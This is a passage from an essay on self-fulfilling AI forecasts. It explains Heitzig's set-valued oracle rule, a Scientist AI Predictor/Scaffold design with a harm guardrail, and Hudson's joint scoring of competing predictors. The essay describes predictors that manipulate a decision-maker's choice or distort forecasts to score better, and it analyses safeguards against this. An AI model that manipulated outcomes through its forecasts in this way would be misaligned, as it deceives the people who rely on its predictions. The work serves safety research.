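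- L is part of each such set C, so F(L) ⊆ F(C) ⊆ C. Since this holds for all of them, F(L) ⊆ L.
- Applying F again gives F(F(L)) ⊆ F(L), so F(L) is also closed under reading and must contain L.

Therefore F(L) = L, and every other solution contains L. This argument works even if the response is not continuous, unlike the 1954 proofs that a correct public forecast exists.

The oracle can compute the smallest answer by starting with the empty set and repeatedly applying F. This requires an assumption about how investors react to a range. In Heitzig's example they respond to its midpoint m, but ambiguity unsettles them and pulls the result towards the baseline in proportion to the width w:

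f(C) = (1 − 0.6w)R(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

| Step | New readings to consider | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the empty set | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 alone | 0.31, 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.31 alone; 0.31 and 0.40 together | 0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.40 |

Continuing in this way fills the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and leaves scattered points up to 0.40. The answer includes 0.1 but omits 0.8 and 0.9, because reactions that start from 0.4 never rise past the unstable forecast of 0.8. In exact arithmetic the values approach 0.1 without reaching it, so Heitzig adds such limits to the answer. Heitzig proves that if f is continuous, this gives the smallest solution that contains its own limits.

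Heitzig also offers an even-handed variant, the smallest solution that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. The same procedure, starting from 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90.

A range with a scatter of extra points is awkward to publish, so Heitzig considers allowing only unbroken intervals. The result is then simple under two conditions. R must be continuous and never fall as the forecast rises, and publishing a range must never produce a result outside the results that its individual numbers would produce. If a is the baseline and p* is the forecast that repeated updating from a approaches, the smallest interval is

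[min(a, p*), max(a, p*)].

Because R never decreases, the sequence a, R(a), R(R(a)) and so on moves in only one direction. The answer must contain every number in the sequence, and the second condition ensures that no range of those numbers produces a value beyond them. For the startup, the interval runs from 0.10 to 0.40.

The example does not fully meet the second condition. Publishing 0.96 to 1 would give a 93.2 per cent chance of success, slightly less than the 93.8 per cent from publishing 0.96 alone. The smallest interval is still 0.10 to 0.40, though it now includes numbers such as 0.35 that no reading produces. If a forecast cannot affect the event, as with rainfall, the answer is a single number.

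### Where the choice goes

Under Heitzig's rule, the oracle has no choice of forecast, provided that it honestly estimates how people will react. But someone has to choose the rule, and that choice affects the startup. The table assumes that investors act on all of what the oracle publishes.

| Published answer | Chance of success that follows |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| 0.4, the counterfactual answer | 31% |
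| 0.10 to 0.40, the smallest interval | 22% |
| 0.10 to 0.90, the even-handed range | 41% |
| 0.9 | 90% |

The smallest interval nearly halves the startup's chances. Heitzig calls the rule value-symmetric because "smallest" refers to how much the set contains, not to low probabilities, and swapping "success" for "failure" would not change the answer. The description is fair, but a founder would still have good reason to prefer the even-handed rule. Heitzig leaves open which rule is better, what shape the smallest answer takes in general, and when the two rules give the same answer.

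The baseline can matter even more. Suppose investors act on the midpoint of an interval. With a baseline of 0.79, the smallest interval is 0.10 to 0.79, and the startup has a 35 per cent chance. With a baseline of 0.81, the interval is 0.81 to 0.90, and the chance is 86 per cent. The baseline describes what would happen if the oracle declined to answer, but somebody must decide what counts as declining and estimate the result. A competitor who controlled that estimate could change the outcome with an error of two percentage points, and if the oracle seldom declined, there would be little evidence of the error.

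The procedure also needs estimates of how people would react to many answers that the oracle never publishes, and Heitzig leaves open how to obtain them. The proposed implementation reduces the danger by training a network only to predict reactions and using a separate program to search for the answer. Training then does not reward the network for favouring one final answer over another, although its estimates could still be wrong.

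Publishing a wide range leaves some of the choice to readers. If investors read "0.10 to 0.90" and all settle on 0.9, the startup has a 90 per cent chance of success, and if they all settle on 0.1, it has a 10 per cent chance. The range is correct either way, but it gives them no common figure to act on. A newspaper could supply one with the headline "Chance of success as high as 90 per cent". Persuasive skill therefore matters more than it did for a single number, because readers still have to settle on an interpretation. An oracle that publishes only the range cannot influence their interpretation further, but one that also discusses it with investors could.

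### Criteria written in advance

A developer could instead accept that somebody must choose among self-consistent forecasts, and make the choice open to inspection. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, take this approach in their plans for Scientist AI, a system meant to predict without having goals. A component called the Predictor estimates probabilities from a fixed body of data. Separate code, called the Scaffold, decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

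q = Q(y | x, do(published forecast = q)),

where Q is the Predictor's probability of event y in context x. The "do" marks an intervention: the Predictor estimates what publishing q would cause, without treating q as evidence about the world.

If several forecasts satisfy the equation, the Scaffold picks one by criteria that people have written down and audited, such as a lower predicted probability of a specified harm. If no forecast satisfies it, the Scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, where the specified harm is a run, the Scaffold would publish 10 per cent rather than 60 or 90. This is steering, but anyone with access to the criteria can see why the Scaffold chose that forecast.

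The approach works best where people agree about what counts as harm, as they probably would about a bank run but not about the election with a divided majority. Bengio and colleagues accept that people will find it difficult to decide how to specify the harm. Heitzig suggests avoiding that decision by using the set-valued rule as the criterion, but Heitzig's rule produces a set, and the Scaffold publishes one forecast.

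The Scaffold also includes a guardrail, which withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with publishing nothing. Suppose a run has a 20 per cent chance without a forecast, or odds of 1 to 4. A self-consistent forecast of 60 per cent would raise the odds to 3 to 2, six times as high. Unlike a persuasion test, this comparison counts the full effect of a forecast, whether it is a bare number or includes an argument. The guardrail therefore does not rely on the Predictor being unpersuasive, but it requires accurate estimates of how people would react.

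It also assumes that withholding a forecast is safe. Many experimental groups given no forecast ended in a bank run, so withholding a calm forecast could do harm. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis. They add that many individually acceptable forecasts could together cause more harm than the limit for a single forecast suggests.

During training, the Predictor gets no reward for the effects of its published forecasts. As with other predictors trained on old data, this does not settle what it will do once people act on its answers. In the discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a forum summary of work on competing predictors, its author raises the same doubt. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding to the data small artificial cases in which predictions do affect outcomes. Their paper gives requirements and proofs for such a system but does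 not test a working one, so it is unknown whether this would be enough.

### Scoring competing predictors against each other

Suppose a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. Some patients have a 90 per cent risk without extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. No single forecast for these patients is self-consistent, and the forecast with the best expected score is 70 per cent, which denies them the extra care. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses this example to introduce a different remedy. The hospital asks at least two predictors for the risk under each treatment, chooses a treatment, and scores each predictor by how much better it did than its rivals.

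With two predictors, A and B, and squared error as the measure, A's expected score is B's error minus A's. If q is the true probability under the chosen action, this is

[(p_B − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p_A − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p_B − q)² − (p_A − q)².

The term q(1 − q) gives a lone predictor a reason to prefer predictable outcomes. Here that term cancels, so A can score well only by being closer to the truth than B.

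In the earlier example, the decision-maker's first action succeeds half the time and the second succeeds a quarter of the time. A lone predictor gains by reporting only 20 per cent for the first. If two predictors both report that figure, and the decision-maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast it receives, the decision-maker takes the second action. Both predictors then score zero if they forecast that action honestly. Either could do better by honestly reporting 50 per cent for the first action. The decision-maker would then take that action, and the honest predictor would expect to gain (0.2 − 0.5)² = 0.09. Exaggerating the second action's prospects also fails, because an honest rival would gain from the error.

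Hudson proves that if all the predictors know the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, and the predictors are honest about that action. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this. The predictors have less incentive to be honest about actions the decision-maker does not take, because nobody sees the results of those actions. Occasionally choosing at random among acceptable actions strengthens this incentive.

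Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. Models trained with ordinary scoring became very accurate about the chosen action, partly by influencing the choice, but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results soon stopped improving. With joint scoring, both accuracy and those results continued to improve. Joint scoring also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. This is encouraging evidence for the mechanism, but only in a small artificial setting.

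The method doesn't require predictors to be unpersuasive, since in theory they gain nothing by changing the decision-maker's mind. But a predictor that knew more than its rival could expect a bigger advantage under some actions than others, so it might still try to influence the choice. Hudson leaves relaxing the assumption of equal information to future work in both the published paper and the 2024 version of *Joint Scoring Rules*.

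In Hudson's setting, forecasts affect the outcome only through one decision-maker's choice of action, so the correct forecast for a given action doesn't depend on which forecast is made. This doesn't hold for a bank run, where the forecast changes what all the depositors do and no single depositor can choose whether the run happens.

Hudson's theorems do not cover that case, but the startup example illustrates what could happen. Suppose investors act on the average of two published forecasts. If one predictor publishes 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average is 0.5 and the true chance of success is 0.42, which is closer to 0.1. A forecast of 0.1 beats every other forecast, because its average with any of them is at most 0.55, well below the unstable forecast of 0.8, so the true chance is always closer to 0.1. Both predictors would therefore publish 0.1, and the startup would probably fail. The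 same calculation for the bank in the newspaper example also gives 0.1, and the bank would probably avoid a run.

Competition removes the predictors' choice in both cases, but whether the result is good depends on the shape of the response function and on how readers combine the forecasts. If investors gave 70 per cent of the weight to the more optimistic forecast, a forecast of 0.9 would beat one of 0.1.

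Asking for forecasts under different actions would still leave the predictor a choice if the crowd could read them. A regulator might ask how likely a bank run is with and without a deposit guarantee, but more than one forecast could come true under the same policy, depending on which one depositors saw. If the regulator kept the forecasts private, depositors could react only to the policy, and joint scoring could work as Hudson intends.
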